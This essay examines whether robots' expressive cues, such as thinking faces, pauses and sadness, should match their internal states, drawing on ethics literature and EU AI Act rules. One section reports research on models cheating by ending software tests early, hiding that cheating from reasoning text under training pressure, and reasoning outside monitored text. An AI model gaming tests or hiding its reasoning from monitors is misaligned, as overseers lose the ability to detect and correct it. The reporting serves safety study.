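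Adelino's posture showed how far the student was from the answer, not how unsure the robot was, because the software already had the right note. A robot that answers open questions needs to estimate its chance of being wrong. One way is to have its language model answer the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. Engineers would then have to compare these estimates with actual accuracy for each kind of question, since a robot that is well calibrated about museum opening hours may be badly calibrated about medicines.

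Even when the software's confidence estimates are calibrated, viewers may misread the expressions that display them. If the robot frowns when its estimated chance of being right is 60% and viewers take the frown to mean 20%, they will distrust too many good answers. The display therefore needs a second test, in which people watch the robot and estimate its chance of being right.

### What a language-model robot could show

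General-purpose language models can now control robots as well as talk through them. In Rao (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, Google's model controls Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, as it learns to step on the pedal of a bin and throw away cans. The model first builds a simulated bin to practise with. Several variables in a system of this kind could trigger an expression:

| Measured variable | What a cue could truthfully convey | What the variable does not show |
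|---|---|---|
| Waiting on the network | "I'm waiting for a server" | That the question is hard |
| Running a tool | "I'm looking this up" or "I'm testing this movement" | That the result will be right |
| Generating reasoning text | "I'm doing more work before I answer" | That the work will improve the answer |
| Estimated uncertainty | "I might be wrong about this" | How much work the system did |

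A plain loading light suits a network delay better than a frown, because the delay does not depend on the question. But the robot may not be able to distinguish a busy server from a reasoning model unless the company that runs the model sends a signal when reasoning begins. Without that signal, the display can accurately show only that the robot is waiting.

Tool use ranges from simple lookup to deliberation. An agent that fetches a train time barely weighs alternatives, but a robot that simulates three ways of opening a bin and chooses the best is deliberating. A designer could reserve a thinking face for the simulation and have the agent say "I'm checking the timetable" during the lookup.

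Effort and uncertainty also need separate cues. A model can spend a long time on a calculation and get an answer that is almost certainly right, or quickly guess an obscure date with very low confidence. People often frown in both situations, so if a robot copied the human frown, viewers couldn't tell whether it signaled effort or uncertainty.

### Checking a cue against the logs

Suppose a robot gives extended processing to 30 of 100 answers and is supposed to narrow its eyes only when it does so. The logs show:

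| | Eyes narrowed | Eyes not narrowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended processing | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Ordinary processing | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

The cue appears before 90% of the answers with extended processing and 10% of the others, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 9. Of the 34 answers that follow the cue, 27 have extended processing, so an observer who infers extended processing from the cue is right 79% of the time. When the cue is absent, the chance of extended processing is about 5%.

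The 79% figure holds only if 30% of answers get extended processing. If the same robot were used in a shop where only 5% of questions needed it, the likelihood ratio would still be 9, but the cue would be right 32% of the time it appeared. An auditor should therefore report both how common the state is and how well the cue tracks it.

To produce such a table, an auditor could proceed as follows:

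1. Define the state in advance, for instance as more than 500 tokens of reasoning text before the answer.
2. Record on one clock when the question ended, when reasoning and tool calls started and stopped, when the face moved, and when the answer began.
3. Sort the answers into the four groups, and compare a sample of the face commands with video of the robot.
4. Measure how long the cue continued after the state had ended.

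The last step would detect characters like those in the experiment by Maslych and colleagues, which could look thoughtful for about 5 seconds after their answers were ready. A table that records only whether the cue appeared would list that as a success.

With 100 answers, the likelihood ratio in the example is only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 18. With 1,000 answers and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to about 7 to 11.

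A scripted cue can also pass this audit by accident. The hypothetical hospital robot tilts its head after every question of more than ten words. If long questions tend to need extended processing, the tilt will have a likelihood ratio above 1, even though the processing doesn't trigger it. An observer who heard the question would learn nothing more about the processing from the tilt.

The auditor can expose this by repeating the same questions with extended processing switched off. A head tilt triggered by the processing should then disappear, but one triggered by question length will still occur.

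### Why more computation need not mean a better answer

Even a cue that tracks extended processing perfectly can appear before answers that are more often wrong, because hard questions get more processing. Suppose, in the example above, that ordinary answers are right 95% of the time and answers with extended processing 70% of the time. About 75% of the answers that follow the cue will then be right, compared with 94% of the rest. Someone who trusts the robot more when it looks thoughtful will be placing more trust in its less reliable answers.

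The extra processing may still have helped. If the system would have answered only 50% of the hard questions correctly without it, the processing added 20 percentage points. An auditor can measure this effect by running the same questions with and without extended processing and marking the answers. The effect can't be measured from timing logs alone. Nor can it be measured by comparing answers that came with the cue to answers that came without it, because the two sets of questions differ in difficulty.

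### Reasoning text as evidence

The text that a reasoning model generates before answering could drive more detailed expressions. A robot might look doubtful when the text mentions a problem, or explain aloud that it rejected a route because the lift was broken. These cues would depend on the text's content as well as its timing, so they would be reliable only if the text accurately recorded what influenced the answer.

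A model's reasoning text often leaves out something that influenced its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by adding hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning text mentioned using the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). A robot that read such text aloud could give a plausible explanation that omitted the real influence on its answer.

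The reasoning text can still be useful evidence. Naru News also describes 2025 OpenAI research on a monitor used to detect when a model cheated by ending software tests early so that it seemed to pass. The monitor caught 60% of cases when given only the model's actions and 95% when also given the model's reasoning.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small run in which training acted on the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. Over the run, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

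The run was not part of any production model. In a similar run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. A robot company could create a similar problem by rewarding a model for reasoning that makes the robot look careful. The model might learn to write careful-sounding text without deciding more carefully, and any expression based on that text would then make the robot look more careful than it is.

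Models do not seem to be good at disguising their reasoning on request. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models had little control over what their reasoning text looked like, and considered this reassuring for people who monitor it. But Cheng reports that Google's models have more control than OpenAI's, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro had an especially large amount.

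Another approach is to change a model's reasoning text partway through. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that models mostly coped with such changes, although the changes affected how efficiently they reasoned. A robot therefore shouldn't treat every doubtful sentence in the text as a sign that its final answer is in doubt. The text may still matter to the answer, because a model may recover by noticing and correcting a bad step.

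Some computation may never appear in the text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) carried a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model reason outside the usual step-by-step sequence. A recurrent-depth model can run the same layers several times before it writes the next token. A thinking face triggered only by reasoning text would not reflect those repeated passes, but engineers could use the number of passes as the trigger instead.

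These problems matter less for a simple cue that means "still working", such as a chatbot's "thinking" label. A robot can show a thinking face while the system is producing text, even when the content of that text isn't reliable enough to use as an explanation.

### Translating internal activity

A model's internal activity might reveal influences that are missing from its reasoning text. Emo-H2A already turns hidden states into emotional expressions, but those expressions don't show what the model is working on.

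A tool that translated a robot's internal activity into words such as "comparing two routes" would let the robot display more detail about its internal state, but the translation could be wrong. Before relying on it, engineers would need to check that the tool produces this description when the robot has two routes to compare, and that suppressing the underlying activity changes how the robot chooses between them.

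## The argument over whether expressions must match internal states

Engineers can link a robot's expression to a measured variable. A stricter proposal would require such a link, so that a system could show a cue of deliberation, feeling or intent only when a corresponding state was present. A robot could look thoughtful only while it was working on an answer, and could look sorry only if it had an internal state that could properly be called regret.

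The proposal requires that a robot never show a cue when the matching internal state is absent, so P(cue | state absent) must be zero. Real systems make errors, so a workable rule would need to allow some false cues. The robot in the audit example narrowed its eyes before a tenth of its ordinary answers, and whether it passed would depend on the limit chosen. The rule also sets no minimum for P(cue | state present), so a robot that never moved its face would comply fully.

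### How far the rule should reach

Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy robot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. The robot already has its answer ready, but it looks up and to one side, says "hmm" and then tells her that she can. This is often bad advice, because ibuprofen can weaken the effect of such tablets.

A strict version of the rule forbids the look and the "hmm", because the robot had nothing left to work out. A reliance version covers only cues that change how far people depend on a system, so it forbids them if they make customers less likely to check with the pharmacist. A disclosure version allows them as long as customers know that they are scripted. The versions also disagree about less serious cases:

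| Scripted cue | Strict version | Reliance version | Disclosure version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy robot looks thoughtful with its answer ready | Forbidden | Forbidden if people check less | Allowed if customers know |
| Toy dinosaur yawns at bedtime | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed if the family knows |
| Robot actor weeps in a play | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed, since the audience knows |

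The strict rule that a robot's expressions must match its internal states requires someone to decide what each expression means. Namba and colleagues meant the robot Nikola's lowered brows to show thinking, but half of viewers' descriptions were of a depressed or aggressive robot. If the designer's meaning counts, a robot can follow the rule and still mislead viewers, but if the viewers' meaning counts, one frown may have to match several states at once because people interpret it differently.

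The reliance version focuses on harm. In an invented example, the pharmacy robot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. If it answers plainly, 40% of customers check with the pharmacist, who catches 20 of the errors. If it acts out thinking first, only 20% check, and the pharmacist catches 10. The performance leaves ten more people with wrong advice, even though the answers are the same. A real pharmacy would have to measure its customers' behaviour to apply the rule. A small study that found no significant effect would not show that a cue was safe.

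Disclosure, which seems the lightest requirement, has to cover the cue itself as well as the fact that the speaker is a robot. Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, suggest that chatbots with typing animations display this notice: "Responses are generated instantly but shown slowly to feel more conversational." The notice would be false for a chatbot that streams text as the model writes it, so engineers would have to check disclosures against the logs, just as they would check cues.

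Even an accurate notice may not change people's reactions. Bhat and Long cite research in which middle school students called ChatGPT "supportive" and "understanding" while acknowledging that it was artificial. Bhat and Long also propose a switch to turn off the typing animation, which would at least let users choose whether to see it.

### Humanlike design as a dark pattern

A dark pattern is a piece of design that exploits people's mental habits to push them towards something they did not want, such as a subscription they struggle to cancel. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, argue that humanlike design can work in the same way, because people readily see minds in objects. They divide it into four levels:

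| Level | What the system presents | Example | Possible uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No humanlike features | "Beep. Boop." | Cleaning and delivery robots |
| 1 | Humanlike features, with reminders that it is a machine | "I'm just a machine" | Most applications |
| 2 | Aims or thoughts of its own, implied and left uncorrected | "I'll think about it" | Exercise coaches, some teaching tools |
| 3 | Feelings, desires or a lasting self | "I love our chats" | Rare emergencies, such as preventing a suicide |

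Babel and colleagues want users to consent before a system operates at any level, through a conversation about its aims and methods instead of a clause buried in an agreement. They also describe an earlier study in which a Nao robot tried to influence people's estimates of how many jelly beans were in a jar. The robot was significantly more persuasive when it said that using its guess would make it happy, a feeling it did not have, than when it cited its computer vision system. The reliance version of the rule would cover this kind of statement.

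The levels classify what a system claims, regardless of what happens inside it. "I'll think about it" belongs to level 2 even if a reasoning model then works for a minute, although a rule that expressions must match internal states would allow the statement. A robot could reach level 1 by reminding people that it is a machine, yet still break that rule by pausing before answers it already has.

### Danaher's three kinds of deception

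The philosopher John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, says that a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that breaks people's normal expectations of that signal and serves some further end. The end may belong to the robot or to somebody else. He distinguishes three kinds by what the signal concerns:

- External state deception is about the outside world, as when a medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment.
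- Superficial state deception suggests a capacity or internal state that the robot lacks. The pharmacy robot's "hmm" seems to be an example.
- Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or state that the robot has. Danaher borrows the example of a robot that turns its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps filming.

Danaher thinks the ordinary rules for human lies can deal with deception about the outside world. He argues that superficial state deception usually isn't deception at all. Nobody can observe another person's feelings directly, so people judge whether a partner's love is genuine by how the partner behaves. Danaher would judge robots the same way. He does not think a biological brain should outweigh behaviour as evidence, because some people who lack much of the usual brain tissue behave like anyone else and surely have real feelings. If a robot consistently acts as though it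 cares about someone, that person has good reason to treat the care as real. He calls this position ethical behaviourism. It concerns what people are justified in believing and leaves open what feelings ultimately are.

Danaher does not treat a single cue as enough evidence. Painted eyes don't show that a robot can see, and a sensible observer would check whether its gaze follows people or whether it can describe their clothes. A scripted pause does badly on this kind of test. Anyone who asked the pharmacy robot a hundred questions would hear the same "hmm" before an answer about opening hours as before one about a drug interaction, which is not how a thoughtful person behaves. But most customers ask only one or two questions, so they never gather the evidence that Danaher's defence depends on.

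Deliberation also differs from love because engineers can check a robot's logs to see whether it was still computing when it looked thoughtful. Danaher's arguments against requiring a biological brain are not reasons to ignore that evidence.

Danaher considers hiding a capacity worse because it can amount to betrayal. The philosopher Avishai Margalit distinguishes thin relations, such as buying something in a shop, from thick ones, such as friendship, which involve a shared history and duties of loyalty. Danaher thinks a companion robot can build a thick relation by laughing with its owner and sharing moments of daily life. If it secretly gathers information for its manufacturer, the owner has reason to rethink the whole relationship, much as people do when they discover a spouse is having an affair. This argument depends on his earlier one, because the robot can betray a friendship only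 if its friendly behaviour created a real one.

The pharmacy robot's customers are not its friends, but Danaher also mentions professional duties of loyalty, such as those a lawyer owes a client. It seems natural to extend these duties to robots that give advice. Danaher recommends asking whose purposes a robot's signals serve.

If the pharmacy robot says "hmm" and then recommends the brand whose manufacturer paid for first place, the pause helps conceal how the robot chose. The same head tilt can therefore be superficial state deception in one robot and hidden state deception in another, and someone watching a video of the head could not tell which it was.

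Members of the public seem to agree with Danaher about which kind of robot deception is worst. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) reports a study by Andres Rosero and colleagues, who asked 498 people about a care robot that lied to a patient, a cleaning robot that secretly filmed and a shop robot that pretended to be in pain. People disapproved most of the secret filming, but they also disapproved more of the false pain than of the lie, which fits less well with Danaher's view that superficial states are mostly innocent. However, each deception came with a different story, so people may have objected to the filming because it invaded privacy and tolerated the lie because it was kind.

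### Deception that nobody intended

Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that a person can be deceived without anyone intending it. They are mainly responding to Sorell and Draper, who hold that deception requires someone to create a false belief on purpose. The Sharkeys point to care homes that give baby dolls to people with dementia. The dolls were designed as toys, but some residents believe theirs is a real baby and give up their own bed for it. A moth's camouflage also deceives birds without the moth intending it. By the same reasoning, a designer who adds "hmm" only to keep a conversation flowing may still deceive the person who hears it.

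The Sharkeys would judge a deception by its likely effects on individuals and society, regardless of intent, and they don't conclude that the designer has done wrong. One harm they fear comes from believing that a robot cares, which might lead lonely people to neglect human company or confide in a product that passes on their secrets. A thinking face is more likely to cause the other harm they describe, in which people overestimate what a robot understands and let it make decisions it is not equipped to make. For example, a robot minding children might not distinguish a child picking up scissors for a craft project from one about to poke them into a toaster.

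Their direct evidence of harm is limited. They draw on studies of children in Romanian orphanages and of infant monkeys raised with artificial mothers, and they acknowledge that the risks of robot companions remain speculative, partly because exposing children to those risks in an experiment would be unethical. For sensitive uses, such as the care of children or frail older people, they would therefore require manufacturers to provide evidence of benefit first, as drug companies must. The reliance version of the matching rule could include a similar requirement, so that a company had to test its robot's thoughtful pauses before using them with medical advice.

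Danaher could object to the pharmacy robot's pause because the robot behaves inconsistently, and the Sharkeys could object because it encourages misplaced trust. They would disagree about a companion robot that was consistently affectionate. Danaher would let its owner treat the affection as genuine, while the Sharkeys hold that current robots have no feelings and deceive anyone who believes they do.

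### The case for scripted cues

Some cues may work even if people don't believe the robot has a mind. Damiano and Dumouchel, whose view Danaher discusses, argue that expressions of emotion trigger reactions before anyone reasons about inner states, and help people coordinate their behaviour. They judge a robot's cue by how useful it is in the relationship, so a "hmm" that stops people talking over the robot can be good. Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* gives a technical reason for humanlike voices. Some speech recognition software handles normal speech better than the halting speech many people use with machines, so designers make the software sound more like a person.

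Smoother timing helps the pharmacy customer, but she is also deciding whether to trust the robot's answer. A cue that persuades her to wait may also persuade her not to check with the pharmacist. If "one moment" or a pulsing light shows equally well that the robot is still preparing its answer, she loses nothing when the robot stops looking thoughtful.

Other defenders admit the deception but argue that it can be good for people. In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) use "benevolent" for deception that aims to benefit the user as well as the developer. *Pacific Standard* describes experiments with rehabilitation robots that under-report how hard a patient is pushing, to help the patient overcome a learned sense of weakness. Shim and Arkin (2016) found that a robot could benefit elderly people by deceiving them during a task that involved both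 movement and thought.

A therapist can measure these benefits in what the patient can do. When software gives advice, though, a deception may improve only the user's opinion of the advice. In *Why Some Apps Use Fake Progress Bars*, Waddell describes a TurboTax animation that supposedly showed the program checking every detail of his tax return. He and a colleague read the website's code and found that the animation took the same time for every user and apparently didn't communicate with the company's servers while it played. A spokesperson for Intuit, which makes TurboTax, said the company used such design elements to offset the stress of filing taxes.

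Adar gave Waddell three conditions for acceptable deception. Designers should prefer an honest solution, the deception should measurably improve the product, and users should prefer the deception if asked. TurboTax could probably meet the first condition by listing the checks it had already made, without the animation. Under the second condition, making users calmer is an improvement only if their tax returns are correct. The animation reassures people whether or not their returns are correct, and someone who is uneasy about a deduction may have good reason to look again.

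A thoughtful pause from the pharmacy robot has the same fault. Kosch et al. (2022) found that people expected to perform better when they believed they had AI support, even though the support was a sham.

Another defence draws on theatre, where the audience knows it is watching a performance. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares the illusions of technology with stage magic, which the magician and spectators create together. Splinter's *Let's look to magicians to better understand technological deception* points out that the audience knows from the costumes, smoke and props to expect a trick.

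A pharmacy counter has none of these signals, and its customers have come for information. A magician who pretends to read minds on stage is entertaining people. If the same magician used the trick to sell them investment advice, they would have reason to complain, even if they had enjoyed the show.

People also choose to keep up some illusions. In *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) use the media scholar Simone Natale's term "banal deception" for misleading features that are part of a technology's ordinary, helpful operation. They cite typing dots as one humanlike cue. Like Natale, they treat users as active participants in their own deception, and they hope users who recognise their part in it can take back some control.

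But agreeing to one pretence does not mean agreeing to all of them. A man who enjoys his companion robot's thoughtful pauses when they discuss films may also ask it about his medication, and it will pause in the same way. He was happy to pretend that it had opinions about films, but he needs to know whether it has checked its answer about the medication. A designer could turn off scripted pauses whenever the conversation moved to advice.

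### Which state would count as regret?

A rule that cues must match internal states also needs a state for each cue to match. For thinking, engineers can measure extra computation that could change the answer. They would have to agree on how much computation is enough, because few people would say a program is pondering when it weighs two routes in a thousandth of a second.

Regret is harder. A person who regrets dropping an egg knows that it fell, knows that another grip might have held it, feels bad and takes more care next time. A robot can do all of this except, perhaps, feel bad. Decision theory and machine learning even have a quantity called regret, which can be written as:

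regret = cost of the choice made − cost of the best available choice

If a delivery robot takes a 12-minute route when a 9-minute one was available, its regret is 3 minutes. A designer could make the robot's face sadder as this number rises, and the expression would match a variable called regret. People who saw the face would still think the robot felt bad about being late.

One solution is to accept a functional equivalent, meaning a state that plays the same role in the robot as the human state does in a person. A robot could then look sorry only if it had detected its mistake and changed how it would act next time. But people might still give in to the robot out of sympathy, as some of BERT's volunteers nearly did when it asked for the job.

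Plainly mechanical signals carry fewer associations from human expressions. A light can show that the robot is still working, and a message can read "Grip failed, changing grip". People may still read too much into these signals, since Babel and colleagues note that people name robot vacuum cleaners and see agency in simple movement. People also have to learn what a new light means, whereas they interpret a frown at once, if not always correctly.

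Designers could also avoid cues of feeling. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in a 2025 essay that companies should not build AI that seems conscious. He expects such systems to have no inner experience, but fears that people will believe they are conscious, become attached to them and campaign for their rights. He would prefer useful assistants that do not claim to have feelings.

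Others think machines might have such states. Danaher notes that a robot could have a functional equivalent of a brain, though he does not claim that present robots feel anything. He also argues that people who are unsure which beings they have duties to should err on the side of including too many, and he cites similar arguments by Erica Neely and by Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza. If a future machine could suffer, a ban on sad faces might hide its distress. But this does not justify scripted sadness, which would appear whether or not the machine was suffering and so make real distress harder to notice.

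A pharmacy can decide which expressions its robot should show without settling whether machines have feelings. If the robot detects that it gave a customer wrong advice, she needs the correction and a way to reach the pharmacist, and a sorrowful face provides neither. A sign that the robot is still checking for drug interactions is more useful. Functional equivalence is enough to make that sign truthful, because the robot only has to be doing the check, whether or not it feels anything.

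### What a blank face hides

A system that shows nothing can mislead people too. Researchers have mistaken a robot that was planning for an idle one, and a robot that states guesses and certainties in the same tone sounds equally sure of both. If a designer chose that tone to conceal the robot's uncertainty, the choice would fit Danaher's definition of hidden state deception. Bhat and Long want chatbots to make uncertainty visible, for instance with confidence bars or an invitation to explore where an answer might be wrong.

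Suppose the robot in the pharmacy example gives 1,000 answers. It is confident about 900, of which 18 are wrong, and doubtful about 100, of which 32 are wrong. Customers who see only a blank face can't tell the doubtful answers from the confident ones, so if 400 of them check, they catch about 20 errors. If the robot marked its doubtful answers and only those 100 customers checked, they would catch 32.

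None of the three versions of the matching rule would require the robot to mark those answers, because each version only limits the cues the robot may show. For advice, the rule would also have to require a system to reveal doubts large enough to affect a user's decision.

The form of the signal also matters. On election night in 2016, The New York Times displayed forecast dials with trembling needles. According to Waddell, readers complained after looking at the code and finding that the movement was random, and some felt tricked. Gregor Aisch, one of the designers, explained that the needle moved only within the forecast's margin of error and trembled less as the forecast became more precise. The range of movement therefore showed how uncertain the forecast was, even though the individual movements were random.

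A robot that fidgeted at random, but more often when it was unsure, would confuse people because they would try to find meaning in each movement. A statement such as "I'm not sure about this one, so please ask the pharmacist" is much harder to misread.

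## What design guidelines and laws require

The pharmacy robot, which looks up and says "hmm" with its answer ready, makes a convenient test case for existing rules, because its customers know that it is a machine. None of the rules below requires a robot's expressions to match its internal states, so most would let the robot carry on:

| Rule | Binding? | Effect on a scripted thinking pause |
|---|---|---|
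| UK Principles of Robotics | No | Allowed unless it exploits vulnerable users |
| British standard BS 8611 | No | A possible hazard for the designer to assess |
| IEEE 7001 and IEEE 7014 | No | Not forbidden, though the robot may have to explain itself if asked |
| EU AI Act: duty to disclose AI | Yes | Ignored |
| EU AI Act: ban on manipulation | Yes | Forbidden if it distorts decisions and is likely to cause significant harm |
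| EU and US consumer law | Yes | Forbidden if it misleads people into decisions such as a purchase |
| California's bot and companion-chatbot laws | Yes | Ignored |

### Voluntary principles and standards

In September 2010, two British research councils brought together people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences to discuss robots. The group wrote five rules for people who design, sell and use robots. Boden, Bryson and colleagues later published the rules formally in *Principles of Robotics* (2016). Under the fourth rule, robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and their machine nature should be transparent. A version for the general public refers to the "illusion of emotions and intent".

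The group was thinking of companion toys. Once an owner is attached to one, the manufacturer could claim that the toy has needs or desires that cost money to satisfy. The group did not object to a robot that sometimes gives the impression of real intelligence, and thought this could even be desirable, as long as people could "lift the curtain" and find out what the robot really was.

By that standard, the pharmacy robot's pause is acceptable for most customers. But many people at a pharmacy counter are old, ill or worried, and the robot can't reliably tell which ones are. A designer following the rule would have to choose behaviour that is safe for the most vulnerable person likely to walk in.

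The group also wondered whether owners should be able to look up a robot's functions in a public register. An entry could explain that the robot's pause is only for effect, but few people waiting for medical advice would read it.

Boden and colleagues write that the EPSRC principles of robotics are not "hard-and-fast laws". In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, Bryson (2016) recalls that nobody had asked the group for a document, and that the academics wanted something to show for their time. The British Standards Institution nevertheless incorporated the principles into BS 8611, its 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots.

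Under BS 8611, designers look for ethical hazards the way safety engineers look for physical ones. The hazards it lists include deception, whether intended or not, and unnecessary humanlike design. A company following the guide would have to treat a pause that makes a robot seem to think as a risk, and weigh that risk against the pause's benefit. The guide is voluntary, but a hospital could require its robot suppliers to follow it.

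The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, publishes two technical standards that apply. IEEE 7001 grades a system's transparency from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users and accident investigators. At the lower levels, users get documentation and training. At higher levels, they can ask the robot why it did something. If a customer asked such a robot why it had paused, it would have to say the pause was scripted to answer accurately, but customers who took the pause for thought would have no reason to ask.

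IEEE 7014, a 2024 standard on emulated empathy, covers systems that detect or simulate emotional states. It includes cognitive states among these, so a scripted thinking face plausibly falls within its scope. Like IEEE 7001, it is voluntary. It gives designers ethical questions to consider and does not ban particular expressions.

### The EU's duty to disclose AI

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose AI systems interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list humanoid robots, robotic pets, avatars and voice assistants among the systems covered. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

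The notice must disclose the "artificial, non-human nature" of whatever the person is talking to. A pharmacy robot that begins with "I'm an AI assistant" meets this requirement, however often it says "hmm" afterwards.

According to the Commission, the duty should help people avoid relying too much on AI systems and adjust their trust accordingly. A scripted pause could work against both aims even if the customer had read and understood the notice.

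Expressive design can affect whether a company needs to give a notice. No notice is required if the use of AI would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. Visible mechanical parts make the use of AI more obvious, while close imitation of a person or an animal makes it less obvious. A designer who gives a robot a convincing face and voice may therefore have to add a notice, but the notice need not mention the robot's expressions.

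The European Commission wants the exception to apply only where there is "almost no doubt left". It also rules out the exception for systems open to members of the public who may not find the use of AI obvious, such as children, older people and people with cognitive disabilities. The pharmacy robot would therefore need a notice even if most customers could see its joints and motors.

One notice that the robot is an AI, given before the first interaction, is usually enough. For riskier uses, including health advice and companion robots, the Commission expects periodic reminders. A pharmacy could use a reminder to explain the robot's pause, but repeating that the robot is an AI would be enough to comply.

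The duty also covers AI agents that contact people on someone else's behalf. They must disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. A caller like Google Duplex would have to disclose both to a restaurant in the EU, but could still use fillers such as "um" afterwards.

Other parts of Article 50 cover related practices but not expressive cues themselves. If the pharmacy robot analysed a customer's face or tone of voice to infer her emotions, the pharmacy would have to tell her. If the robot then put on a worried look, the Act wouldn't require anyone to tell her that the look was scripted.

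A company whose system generates synthetic speech must add a machine-readable mark to the audio. The mark would let software recognise a robot's "hmm" as synthetic, but a customer couldn't hear the mark, and it wouldn't indicate whether the robot was still working on a response when it made the sound.

The Act may not cover some robots at all. The Commission excludes simple automatic replies that follow fixed rules, because they do not meet the legal definition of an AI system. Article 50 might therefore not apply to a robot that chose every answer from a short fixed list, although its scripted pauses could be just as misleading as those of a robot running a language model.

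### When manipulation becomes illegal

The AI Act also bans some manipulation outright, whether or not people know they are dealing with AI. The ban, in Article 5(1)(a), took effect on 2 February 2025, two days before the Commission published draft guidance on it, as DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) recounts. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divide it into four conditions:

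1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

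All four must hold, with a plausible causal link from the technique to the distortion and from the distortion to the harm.

The pharmacy robot clearly meets the first condition if it counts as an AI system. Whether it meets the second is arguable. The Commission describes deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. The robot's upward look, "hmm" and wait together falsely suggest that it is still working on an answer, though a company could argue that "hmm" contains no information because it is not a statement. The company could not defend itself by saying that it only wanted the robot to seem natural, because the ban doesn't depend on intent.

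The guidelines list "temporal manipulation" among the subliminal techniques, defining it as altering people's perception of time in a way that makes them impatient or dependent. The thinking poses that Maslych and colleagues tested made long waits seem shorter, but they made people, if anything, less impatient. Even the listed techniques are legal unless the other conditions also hold.

To meet the third condition, the Commission requires a substantial impact on behaviour rather than a minor influence. In the invented example from the ethical argument, the pause halved the share of customers who checked with the pharmacist. A regulator could reasonably call that a material effect. The company would reply that the pharmacist was standing a few metres away and that every customer knew the adviser was a robot.

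Telling customers about the robot would help the company, because the European Commission treats disclosure as a way to reduce the risk of deception. But the Commission also notes that deceptive techniques can still distort people's behaviour "despite the information notices", and in such cases the ban may still apply.

The fourth condition depends on what the robot gets wrong. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, mention important adverse effects on physical and psychological health and on financial interests. The pause in the example left ten more people with wrong advice. Significant harm would be reasonably likely if that advice concerned a drug that can cause dangerous bleeding, but not if it concerned when to take a vitamin tablet. The same pause from Alex, the virtual friend in a café, would almost certainly be legal.

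False information that a system produces by accident may also fall outside the ban, especially if the company has warned users about the system's limits and added safeguards. The Commission makes an exception for sensitive settings such as health. This defence would not apply to the pharmacy robot in any case, because its pause before every answer is deliberate.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. This ban also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. A companion robot that cried whenever its elderly owner tried to cancel an expensive subscription seems a stronger case than the pharmacy robot, since the manufacturer would profit directly and the owner's costs could add up.

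Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. A regulator would also struggle to prove a case with the existing research. Most experiments on scripted thinking cues measured ratings, and the 9-second delay that made a chatbot seem more thoughtful did not significantly change how much people trusted it. To act against the pharmacy, the regulator would need figures on how many of its customers stopped checking and what happened to them.

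### Which EU dates changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed many duties, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties that matter most for expressive robots did not move:

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
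| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking synthetic output, for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in products under EU safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The first three therefore apply in December 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* both confirm that the extra time for older systems covered only the marking of synthetic output. A company that fails to tell people they are dealing with AI can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The amendment also banned AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent and those that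 create child sexual abuse material, but neither ban concerns expressive cues.

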